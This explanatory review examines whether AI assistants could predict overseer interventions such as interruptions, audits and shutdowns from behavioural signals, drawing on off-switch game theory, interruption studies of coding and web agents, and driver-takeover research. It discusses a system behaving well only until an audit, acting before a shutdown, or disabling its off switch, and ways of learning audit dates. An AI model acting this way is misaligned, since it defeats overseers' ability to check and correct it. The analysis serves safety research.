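# Can AI assistants tell from behaviour that an overseer is about to intervene?

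## What would have to be inferred, and how accuracy is measured

People who oversee an AI system watch what it does and step in when they see a problem. An AI assistant often receives messages from its overseer, and with access to a camera, microphone or smartwatch it could also receive the overseer's facial expressions, tone of voice and pulse. Researchers in several fields have built software that tries to read stress, deception or intention from such material. The accuracy of that software matters for AI safety because people sometimes have plans, such as a shutdown or an audit, that they don't want the system to anticipate.

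The *overseer* is the person who watches an AI system, called the *monitored system*, and can step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines an *intervention* as the action an overseer takes when monitoring reveals a risk, from correcting one output to retraining the whole system. Four kinds would be useful for the system to foresee. An interruption stops the system in the middle of a task, usually to redirect it. In a takeover, the overseer continues the task in person, as a driver does when an automated car returns control. An audit is an examination of the system's work or records, and a shutdown ends its operation.

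These interventions differ in how much time passes between the decision and the action. A programmer may decide to interrupt a coding agent within a second of seeing a bad command. Gaube and colleagues place that sort of decision in a real-time layer of oversight, separate from slower layers in which developers study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. Audits and planned shutdowns will often come from the slower layers. The person at the keyboard may then know nothing of the plan, in which case their face and typing could not reveal it.

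### Why a forecast of shutdown matters

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard model of a machine's incentives around its own shutdown. A robot can take an action worth some amount *U* to a human. It aims to maximise the human's payoff but does not know whether *U* is positive or negative. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. If the robot thinks *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could have either sign.

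The result depends on the human's press of the switch giving the robot information about *U*. If the human presses at random, waiting never beats the better of the other two options. A shutdown that an organisation has scheduled to save money is close to random in this sense, because its date is unrelated to the merits of what the system is doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note a limitation of their model, which is that the press is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Given another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. An overseer's voice and typing could be such a source. The model doesn't cover a system whose goals conflict with the overseer's. Such a system could use a forecast more simply, by behaving well until the audit is over or by acting before the shutdown.

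In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model a human and an AI that each see part of the situation, and show that the best policy sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human. In one example, a user wants files deleted and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the assistant knows only whether its deletion code suits the old version or the new one. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly (−1), but new code on the old version crashes the computer (−5). Code that matches the version scores +3 on the old and +5 on the new. If the assistant always asks first, the pair scores 1 on average. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. The paper also proves that giving the AI less information can make it defer less often, so withholding information does not always make the off switch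 safer. This is a reason to be careful about what to withhold, but it doesn't undermine the case for keeping an audit date private, because the hidden facts in the model concern whether an action is good, and an audit date is a different kind of secret.

### From a signal to a plan

A *behavioural signal* is anything observable about a person's conduct or body, such as gaze, typing rhythm, voice or pulse. To forecast an audit from such a signal, a system has to infer a bodily state from the signal, a cause from the state, an intention from the cause, and a plan with a date from the intention.

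An overseer who isn't stressed may have a raised pulse from climbing stairs and type erratically because the keyboard is unfamiliar. If the overseer is stressed, the reason may only be that they are late for a meeting, and a pulse reading doesn't show what the stress is about.

Even if the monitored system caused the overseer's irritation, that irritation does not amount to an intention to stop the system. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. Users pushed back in words, with corrections or reports of failure, after roughly 46% of prompts. They interrupted the agent mid-task in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's work on it. Verbal pushback was thus about ten times as common as interruption. Finally,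 an overseer can be determined to audit a system without having a date in mind.

The chain also fails in the opposite direction, when people intervene without strong feeling. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code. In 32% of them, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users stopped an agent that was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% they had received enough help to go on alone. The percentages are rough because Claude assigned the labels and Anthropic could not check them by reading the sessions. But a stress detector would find very little in a user who stops the agent because the job is nearly done.

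A model trained on enough recorded interruptions can learn a direct association between what it observes and what happens next, without working through the chain step by step. The task may also be more informative than the person. Baumann and colleagues looked at the last thing agents did before users cut them off. In 14.7% of cases it was the command that ends planning and begins execution, although that command makes up only 0.1% of the agents' actions. An agent could learn to expect a stop at that point without observing the user. This kind of learning needs many past examples, which are plentiful for interruptions but scarce for shutdowns. It also doesn't explain why the association holds, so there is no way to know in advance whether it will hold for a different overseer.

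### Sensitivity, precision and the base rate

Whichever route a detector takes, we measure its accuracy by comparing its flags with what happens next. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events that the detector flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-events that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity is conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows when the prediction is made. Precision is conditional on the flag, so it is the figure that matters to anyone deciding whether to act.

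Precision depends on the *base rate*, meaning how often the event occurs at all. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Out of all occasions, a fraction *s* × *b* are events that the detector flags, and a fraction *f* × (1 − *b*) are non-events that it flags by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives Bayes' rule:

precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

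In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, ranging from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These developers had all chosen to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool, so this is a sample of enthusiasts. Using data from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions behind them interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. The base rate therefore depends on the overseer's habits, and also on the unit of counting. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts, so interruptions in 4.5% of turns amount to more than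 one for every two sessions.

An 80% sensitivity with a 20% false-alarm rate would be a respectable result for many of the signals that researchers have tried. In 1,000 turns at a base rate of 4.5%, a detector with those rates catches 36 of the 45 interruptions but also flags 191 of the 955 turns without one, so only 36 of its 227 flags, or 16%, are correct. If the event is an audit that falls on one session in 200, a rate chosen for illustration, the same detector raises 203 flags in 1,000 sessions, with 4 of them correct. The last row of the table shows a detector barely better than chance, with 54% sensitivity and a 46% false-alarm rate.

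| Sensitivity / false-alarm rate | Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 80% / 20% | 9% | 72 | 182 | 28% | 0.42 |
| 80% / 20% | 4.5% | 36 | 191 | 16% | 0.26 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.5% | 4 | 199 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 54% / 46% | 4.5% | 24 | 439 | 5% | 0.10 |

A flag multiplies the odds of the event by *s*/*f*, which is 4 for the better detector and about 1.2 for the weaker one, so a very unlikely event is still unlikely after a flag. If an audit happens once in 200 sessions, a detector with 80% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for half of its flags to be right, which is fifty times lower than the rate in the example.

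A flag that is right 2% of the time can still be useful if acting on a false alarm does little harm. Van Calster and colleagues describe a medical example in which surgeons deciding how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour often choose the more drastic option once the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. A monitored system that could respond to a flag with a few minutes of extra-careful work could sensibly do so at 2% or less, because it would lose almost nothing by being wrong. A system that responded by tampering with its off switch would expose itself on nearly every false alarm. Low precision therefore protects an overseer much better against drastic reactions than against a system that quietly behaves well whenever it flags a possible check.

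### Single-number scores

Research papers often reduce all this to one score. Plain accuracy, the share of correct calls, is the least helpful for rare events, because a detector that never flags anything is 95.5% accurate when interruptions come in 4.5% of turns. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity and runs from 0 to 1. In the table, it drops from 0.80 to 0.04 for the same detector as the event becomes rarer, so an F1 score from a laboratory dataset with equal numbers of events and non-events is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. Van Calster and colleagues, who compared 32 measures, also object that F1 ignores the non-events a detector correctly leaves alone and that its value changes if one swaps the labels of the two outcomes.

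Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the user picks the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds as the probability that a random event scores higher than a random non-event, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing detectors across studies, but it does not show how often a flag will be right. The example's yes-or-no detector, with its 80% and 20% rates, has an AUC of 0.80 in every row where it appears, including the one where 98% of its flags are false.

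### New people and new studies

Detectors of stress or intention learn from recordings of people, and their scores depend heavily on which recordings the researchers hold back for the test. In a *leave-one-subject-out test*, they train the model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person. A common alternative is to split all the recordings at random, which puts data from the same person in both the training and test sets. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an imaginary group of four people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that has to diagnose someone it wasn't trained on from their walking speed does about as well as chance. With ten recordings per person and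 a random split, it scores 100%, because it can identify each person by their speed and was given their diagnosis in training.

The effect is large in real data too. Saeb and colleagues trained a model to recognise six everyday activities from a smartphone's motion sensors. With random splits, the error was about 2%. When they tested it on people left out of training, the error was 27% with two people in the data and around 7% with thirty. They also reviewed 62 published studies and found that 28 had used random splits. Collecting more recordings from the same people does not solve the problem. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, note that 600 segments of brain recording from 30 people count as only 30 cases if the claim is about new people.

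The right test depends on the situation the detector will face. Leave-one-subject-out testing suits an assistant that meets an overseer for the first time. An assistant that has worked with one overseer for months could use a *personalised model*, trained on earlier data from that person, which should be tested on data from later days. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of emotion detection from pulse signals in daily life, includes both tests. It divides each participant's data by whole days because two samples from the same minute are too alike for one to be used in training and the other in testing. Work on wearable stress sensors gives an idea of how much training on a person's own data improves accuracy.

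Even a fair test covers only one group of people in one study. The Center for Open Science announced the results of the SCORE research programme in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE distinguishes reproducibility (the same data and analysis give the same result), robustness (other reasonable analyses of the same data agree) and replicability (which requires new data). The success rate of replications depends on the criterion chosen. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), one of the SCORE papers, applied thirteen criteria and got rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. The change in effect size is easier to interpret. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

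That shrinkage matters for detection. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.25 between group and score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and a correlation of 0.10 to about 0.56, close to the coin-like detector in the table. A behavioural signal can therefore replicate, with a second study again finding a statistically significant difference, and still be nearly useless for judging one overseer on one occasion. For a trained detector, the closest thing to replication is what Van Calster and colleagues call external validation, a test on people from another place, time or setting. Building a better model from the same public recordings improves the analysis, but checking whether the signal was real in the first place requires data from new people.

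## Language models that predict when a user will interrupt a web agent

The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in a browser. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded people working with such an agent and had language models predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in. They wanted to build agents that stop and ask at the right moment, but a system could use the same predictions to try to avoid interruption.

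### The recordings and the prediction task

Twenty people each completed 20 web tasks with CowPilot, a browser extension that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in this study. All participants did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each chose another ten. CowPilot highlights each action it proposes, and the user can let it go ahead, pause it or take over. Guo and colleagues named the dataset of 400 recordings CowCorpus.

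At each step, the predicting model receives a screenshot, the page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its buttons, links and fields), the history of actions by the agent and the user, and the agent's proposed next action. It outputs one of two labels, meaning "ask the user" or "continue". The model's only information about the user is their earlier actions in the same task, with no data on their face, voice or typing rhythm, so CowCorpus mostly tests how well a model can predict interruptions from the task itself.

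Guo and colleagues described each participant with four measures: how often they intervened, how many steps they took relative to the agent, how late in the task those steps came, and how often they handed control back afterwards. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into four styles. *Hands-off* users rarely intervened. *Takeover* users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. *Hands-on* users intervened often and alternated with the agent. *Collaborative* users made short, early corrections and let the agent continue.

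For the prediction task, the researchers excluded the Hands-off group because its recordings contained no interventions. They divided the rest into 1,247 training steps and 251 test steps. They kept all the steps from a recording in the same set, but recordings from the same person could appear in both sets, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the trained models would do with a new overseer.

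Besides accuracy and F1, Guo and colleagues report a *Perfect Timing Score*. They calculate it for each real intervention and then average:

score = σ(*c* − 0.2 × Σ*d*²) / σ(1)

Here *c* is 1 if the model flags the exact step of the intervention and 0 if it doesn't, *d* is how many steps before the intervention each false alarm occurs, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct flag with no earlier false alarm scores 1. A false alarm lowers that score to 0.94 if it comes one step early and to 0.02 if it comes five steps early. As printed, the formula would give 0.68 to a model that never flags anything. Guo and colleagues report a score of 0 for that strategy, so they must have scored missed interventions in some other way.

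### How well the models did

Guo and colleagues tested three commercial models without further training: GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, by training them further on CowCorpus.

| Model or strategy | Step accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
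| Flag every step | 14.7% | 15% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Never flag | 85.3% | – | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 18% | 32% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 18% | 22% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 21% | 43% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 22% | 57% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 27B before fine-tuning | 23.9% | 15% | 92% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 27B after fine-tuning | 85.3% | 50% | 22% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
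| LLaVA 8B before fine-tuning | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA 8B after fine-tuning | 81.7% | 47% | 22% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Claude and GPT-4o have a lower F1 than the strategy of flagging every step, and Gemini is only slightly above it.

According to the abstract, fine-tuning gave a "61.4–63.4% improvement in intervention prediction accuracy". These are percentage-point gains in step accuracy. Gemma rose from 23.9% to 85.3% and LLaVA from 18.3% to 81.7%. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps, so a model that never predicted an intervention would be right at the other 214, or 85.3%. The fine-tuned Gemma had the same accuracy because it predicted 16 interventions, 8 correctly and 8 wrongly, so it gained as many correct steps as it lost.

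The gains are large mostly because the models did so badly before training. Gemma originally predicted an intervention at about 220 of the 251 steps and caught 34 of the 37 interventions. After training, it predicted very few and caught 8. LLaVA's published rates imply that before training it gave neither of the two permitted answers at 29 of the 37 interventions, so much of its improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form.

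Fine-tuning made a model's flags stronger evidence of an intervention, an improvement that step accuracy doesn't show. A flag from Claude or GPT-4o multiplied the odds of an intervention by only about 1.3, and a flag from Gemini by 1.6. A flag from the fine-tuned Gemma multiplied them by nearly 6, more than a flag from the 80%/20% detector in the earlier example, although Gemma missed almost four in five interventions. If its error rates held in coding sessions, where interruptions occur in 4.5% of turns, about 21% of its flags would be right. For an event that happens once in 200 occasions, about 3% would be right.

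These results depend on very few events. If one of Gemma's eight correct flags had been wrong, its F1 would have dropped to 0.26, the same as flagging everything. Gemma leads Claude by 0.01 on the timing score. Leaving out the Hands-off users also inflates precision and F1, because it makes interventions more common in the test than they were among all participants.

Two changes to the prompt that often help language models gave mixed results. Adding two worked examples lowered the F1 of all three commercial models, and letting Claude and Gemini reason before answering lowered theirs slightly. But with both changes, Gemini reached 0.32, the highest F1 in the study and above the fine-tuned Gemma, though this figure appears only in the appendix. Guo and colleagues suggest that people intervene intuitively and that a model becomes hesitant when it has to justify its answer. This explanation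 fits the drop in Claude's timing score from 0.29 to 0.16 with reasoning, but not the rise in Gemini's sensitivity from 51% to 57% when reasoning was added to a prompt with examples.

One experiment in the appendix tests the effect of including the user's earlier actions, the only input about the person. Including them raised Claude's step accuracy from 76% to 81%, which Guo and colleagues read as evidence that the history helps. But the F1 scores they report, averaged over intervention and non-intervention steps, are the lowest possible at those accuracies, which means Claude caught no interventions with or without the history. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Accuracy is also misleading in their comparison of inputs. Claude was more accurate with the screenshot and accessibility tree together than with the tree alone (75% against 70%), but its F1 was lower (0.16 against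 0.21).

Information about a user's style may be more useful. Guo and colleagues trained another version of LLaVA for each of the three remaining groups, and the Hands-on and Collaborative versions had the best timing scores for their own groups. The Hands-on version did better than the Takeover version for Takeover users, probably because the Takeover recordings contained only 11 intervention steps.

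The researchers then built these versions into PlowPilot, a modified CowPilot that uses the same agent to carry out tasks but asks for the user's input only when it predicts an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, four of them from the original group, and their ratings on six questions averaged 36.8% higher than the original group's ratings of CowPilot. This is encouraging for the design, but it is weak evidence that the predictions were right, because PlowPilot also required less attention and people might have liked any version that bothered them less. A comparison with an agent that asked equally often at random moments would have shown whether the timing of the requests mattered.

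### Tests with newer models

The commercial models tested on CowCorpus date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones are now in use. No one seems to have published CowCorpus results for the newer models, so the evidence on them comes from related tasks.

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and a Claude model a record of the 56 actions a coding agent took while fixing a bug. For each action, the models judged whether the agent should pause, reflect or clarify something. GPT-5.4-mini never judged that any of these was needed. The larger models did, and their F1 scores, where they could be calculated, ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 in the detailed results, well below the upper end of 0.40 reported in the abstract. The scores were also unstable. One Claude setup scored 0.55 in an earlier run and 0.22 when Modgil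 repeated it.

The human annotators in this study disagreed almost as badly. Three annotators with identical instructions flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Their agreement on where to intervene was barely above chance. This is limited evidence, because it comes from a single recording and the annotators were onlookers judging when someone should step in, which can differ from when a particular user does. But if the disagreement is typical, a forecast that ignores who the overseer is can't be very accurate. Modgil also tried a program that estimated how frustrated a human would be in the agent's place. It raised alarms on 39% to 83% of actions, and according to a later correction to the paper, the program had no way to lower the frustration score.

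Another way to test how well a model understands a user is to have it write the user's next message. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna do this for 89 recorded coding sessions. Luna had a large advantage over a real assistant, because other models had already read the whole session and listed what the user wanted, what they would accept and what had prompted each request. A judge model then compared each generated message with the real one. The average similarity was 53.2 out of 100, or about 3.1 on the judge's scale from 1 to 5, and it fell to 44.9 when Luna had to write three messages in a row.

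Kim and colleagues also removed a profile of the user's writing style, which lowered the score for single messages by only 1.4 points. A simpler simulator with the same list of wants, but which did not track them through the session, scored just 26.3. Most of the predictive value therefore came from tracking the state of the work, and little from the user's writing style.

Even this test concerns what users say after the agent has finished its turn. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that Kim and colleagues drew on, simulated users cannot interrupt an agent mid-turn. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) does interrupt web agents, but at preset points, to test how well they cope. It is not known whether a 2026 model could predict a real user's interruption much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

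### Why people step in

Participants in CowCorpus said they intervened mostly because of what the agent did. It clicked the wrong element, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. It ignored a stated constraint, such as a $100 limit on shoes, or wrongly guessed a preference the user had never mentioned. Sometimes users took over because a page had a captcha or a menu the agent could not operate.

Software developers report similar reasons for intervening. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When asked why they intervene, 65% chose the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% chose changes beyond what they had requested. Fewer chose an agent about to modify files it should leave alone (35%) or run a risky command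 (34%). These percentages count developers who recall ever having each reason, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's classification of individual interruptions, in which missing context and corrections made up the largest group. The survey also used a convenience sample, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific.

If the agent's mistakes are the main cause of interruptions, the agent may predict an interruption better by examining its own behaviour than by studying the user. It already has a complete record of that behaviour and needs no camera or keystroke log. It can check whether it has repeated a failed command, edited files outside the request or gone well past the expected cost. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) takes the same approach in robotics, using features of a robot's motion to predict when people will correct it.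 *SWE-Together* also found a link between errors and corrections across agents, with simulated users correcting better-performing agents less.

An agent can learn only so much this way, because it usually avoids the mistakes it recognises in time, and the remaining interruptions tend to follow mistakes it did not recognise. A separate model that checks the agent's work might catch more of these mistakes, but it would still have to guess whether the overseer has noticed them, and overseers often aren't looking closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, while 64% often approve at least one type of action, such as internet access or a privileged command, without close review. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. Most looked through the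 agent's work after it had finished, and others followed the steps as they happened when a task was ambiguous or risky. The same error might therefore lead one person to interrupt immediately and another to complain an hour later.

Knowing the overseer's habits should therefore help predict interventions, even if knowing their mood that day does not. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, differences between kinds of work accounted for 2.1%, and the other 70.3% was unexplained. An agent could learn some of these habits by asking. Among developers who had intervened because of excessive time or cost, 63% wanted the agent to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of other developers. However, Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents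 rarely stop to ask for clarification.

An agent can use its own errors to predict only the interventions that those errors cause. For example, it can infer from a string of failed commands that its user is likely to stop it, but not that someone scheduled an audit last month.

### Reading a person's aims from their screen

A system would need a wider view of the overseer's activities to anticipate a plan of that sort. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, tested how well a month of screen activity can be used to predict what someone will do next. They used 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people's phones, taken in March and April 2021. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds.

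Shaikh and colleagues' predictor, LongNAP, uses a user's last 16 actions to predict the next eight, which span about two minutes. It first generates a guess about what the user is doing, then uses it to search its notes on that user's past behaviour before making a prediction. The researchers trained one copy per person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. A judge model scored the similarity between predicted and actual actions from 0 to 1. LongNAP averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best result from prompting Gemini 3.0 Flash without further training.

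A score of 0.5 means roughly that the main actions match, while details or their order may differ. LongNAP reached that score in 17.1% of cases, and in 25.9% of the tenth of predictions in which it was most confident. This is well above chance, since the behaviour could continue in thousands of ways, but about three in four of its most confident predictions were still substantially wrong. Better results may be possible, since LongNAP uses a small model with 7 billion parameters and was still improving when the training budget ran out. The same judge model supplied the reward in training and the score in the test, which could have inflated LongNAP's results, although human raters also preferred its predictions to those of the alternatives.

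Unlike CowCorpus, the experiment compares results for familiar and new people. For five of the participants, copies trained on their own data averaged 0.38. A single model trained on ten other people averaged 0.26 on the same five, only slightly above the 0.23 Gemini achieved with examples from the user's past. Some people were much easier to predict than others. One of the two highest scores, 0.46, was for someone who used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys.

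A user's aims and circumstances may be easier to infer than what the user will do in the next two minutes. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), a language model read the last 200 e-mails of each of 18 participants and wrote statements about each person, with a confidence from 1 to 10. The participants judged 76% of the statements to be accurate, including all of those with a confidence of 10. Some statements were specific, such as one about a person's annoyance with notifications from a particular website, but others would be true of almost anyone, such as one that a participant knew investing carries a risk of loss.

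Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the confidence ratings were informative, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 is perfect). The system scored 0.17. Giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so the ratings added little overall, although the most confident statements were reliable.

The system was most confident when the information was on the screen in plain words. In one example, it was fully confident from a wedding invitation that the user had been invited, but had a confidence of only 0.4 that the user would need to buy or rent a suit. Similarly, if an overseer lets an assistant read their e-mail and calendar, and the date of an audit appears there, the assistant can find it without inferring anything from the overseer's behaviour.

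## Gaze and bodily signals before a driver takes back control

The models tested on CowCorpus had no data on the user's face or body. The driver of a partly automated car is also an overseer, and researchers in automated driving have for years recorded drivers' eyes, hands, pulse and brain activity in the seconds before a takeover.

At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or use a phone until the car issues a *takeover request*, such as a warning tone. Most research on takeovers is about how drivers respond to these requests, but takeovers that drivers begin without a request are more relevant to whether an AI assistant can predict an intervention.

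### What DeepTake predicted

Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *DeepTake*, combined most of the signals that a car could plausibly collect from its driver. Twenty people aged 18 to 30 sat at a simple simulator, wearing eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for pulse and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. While the simulated car drove itself, they talked to the experimenter, used their phones, read articles or did arithmetic. Each of them went through 45 events in about an hour. The researchers dropped three people because of missing data, leaving 17 drivers and 765 events. (The "2 million observations" in the paper are individual sensor readings, 2,560 per event.)

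For each event, a small neural network received data from the 10 seconds before the takeover request. The data covered gaze, pupil size, heart-rate variability, skin conductance, the driver's current side task, and the car's speed and position. The network also received the driver's gender and answers to questionnaires about stress and workload. Separate versions of the network predicted three outcomes.

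| Outcome | Categories | DeepTake | Best of six other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Pressed the takeover buttons, or didn't | 96% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6–6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | Stayed in the blocked lane, moved over safely, swerved too far | 83% | 82% |

The six other models used a reduced set of inputs, which may partly explain the gaps in the table.

Pakdamanian and colleagues defined "intention" narrowly. They recorded an intention to take over if the driver pressed two buttons on the steering wheel after a request, and no intention if the driver hadn't pressed them by the time the car reached the hazard. The network therefore predicted whether a distracted driver would respond to a request. The request set the timing, so the network did not have to predict when a driver would decide to step in.

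Nine of each driver's 45 events come closer to an unprompted takeover. In these silent failures, an obstacle blocked the lane and the car gave no warning, so anyone who took over had noticed the problem without the car's help. Of the other 36 events, 18 had a correct warning and 18 had a false alarm. The published results for intention pool all three kinds of event, so there is no separate accuracy figure for silent failures. The paper also doesn't explain where the 10-second window ended when there was no request. Even in the silent failures, drivers who took over were reacting to an obstacle on the screen, and the experimenters had told them in a briefing that the system might fail to ask them to take over.

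The researchers left the type of alarm out of the inputs because it would have revealed what was coming, but they included the distance to the hazard. A false alarm has no hazard to measure, so this input may have helped the network tell the events apart. The paper lists distances of 98 to 131 metres, but the warning sounded at roughly 140 metres, so some of the measurements may have been taken after the warning.

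### How far to trust the 96%

One outcome for intention was more common than the other, so Pakdamanian and colleagues balanced them with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer outcome by interpolating between similar real ones. This is a standard way to train on unbalanced data, but it can distort a test. If researchers apply it before setting the test data aside, the test may contain near-copies of training examples. If they apply it to the test data itself, the score no longer reflects how often drivers really respond. The paper does not make clear whether either happened. Its text also doesn't give the share of events in which drivers pressed the buttons, so readers can't compare the 96% with the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

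There are also two accounts of how the researchers divided the data. In one, they randomly assigned 70% to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. In the other, they used ten-fold cross-validation and checked that each driver's data stayed in one group. Only the second method would test the network on drivers it had not seen in training. With the random split, the questionnaire answers could have identified the driver, much as walking speed did in the example from Saeb and colleagues. The test set would also have held only about 115 events, so 96% accuracy would mean four or five errors.

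Pakdamanian and colleagues compare DeepTake with earlier work on takeover time and readiness, where accuracies ranged from 61% to 79%, but these figures come from different tasks. Lotz and Weissenberger got 61% when they sorted takeover times into four classes, and Braunagel and colleagues got 79% when they sorted drivers into high and low readiness. If the classes were equally common, guessing would score 25% on the first task and 50% on the second. DeepTake's own accuracy dropped from 93% to 77% when it sorted takeover times into five classes instead of three. These differences make it hard to tell how much DeepTake improves on earlier work.

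Readiness also differs from intention. For *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) filmed 11 people in a Tesla that was driving itself on Californian freeways. Observers rated the driver's readiness from 1 to 5 for every two seconds of video. A model that used the driver's gaze, hands, posture and feet came within 0.449 points of the observers' averaged ratings. The study did not predict any actual takeovers, and an alert driver with both hands near the wheel gets a high rating even if they have no wish to take over. The result is still good for a safety system that needs to know whether the driver is paying attention.

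### Takeovers that drivers start themselves

On real roads, drivers start most takeovers without a request. Schwager (2026), in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, describes an analysis by Gershon and colleagues of 14 people who each drove for a month with Cadillac's hands-free system. Drivers initiated more than four in five of the 2,610 takeovers. The researchers also classified the decision behind 399 takeovers in which the driver switched straight from hands-free to manual driving. About 56% were immediate reactions to the road, 12% were part of a manoeuvre, and 32% were strategic, meaning they belonged to a longer plan.

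The strategic takeovers are the closest parallel to a planned shutdown. A driver who plans to leave the motorway at a certain exit may have decided this before setting out, and for most of the drive there is no reason for their eyes or pulse to show it. The destination entered in the navigation system would be a much better way to predict the takeover.

Schwager's own research with Porsche suggests that drivers' past behaviour also helps predict interventions. Participants drove with a cruise control that sets its speed from speed limits and the shape of the road, and noted their reason for each intervention. More than half of the interventions were voluntary adjustments to suit personal taste. People's behaviour was too inconsistent for general rules to work well, but some drivers repeatedly intervened at the same places. A car with a map and a record of earlier drives could predict such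 an intervention minutes ahead without observing the driver.

Schwager then built a prototype that changed its speed at places where the driver had previously intervened. In a simulator study, drivers intervened significantly less often and were more satisfied. The prototype used its record of interventions to avoid further ones, but this was benign because it did so by driving as the person wanted.

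### Predicting a takeover from the road

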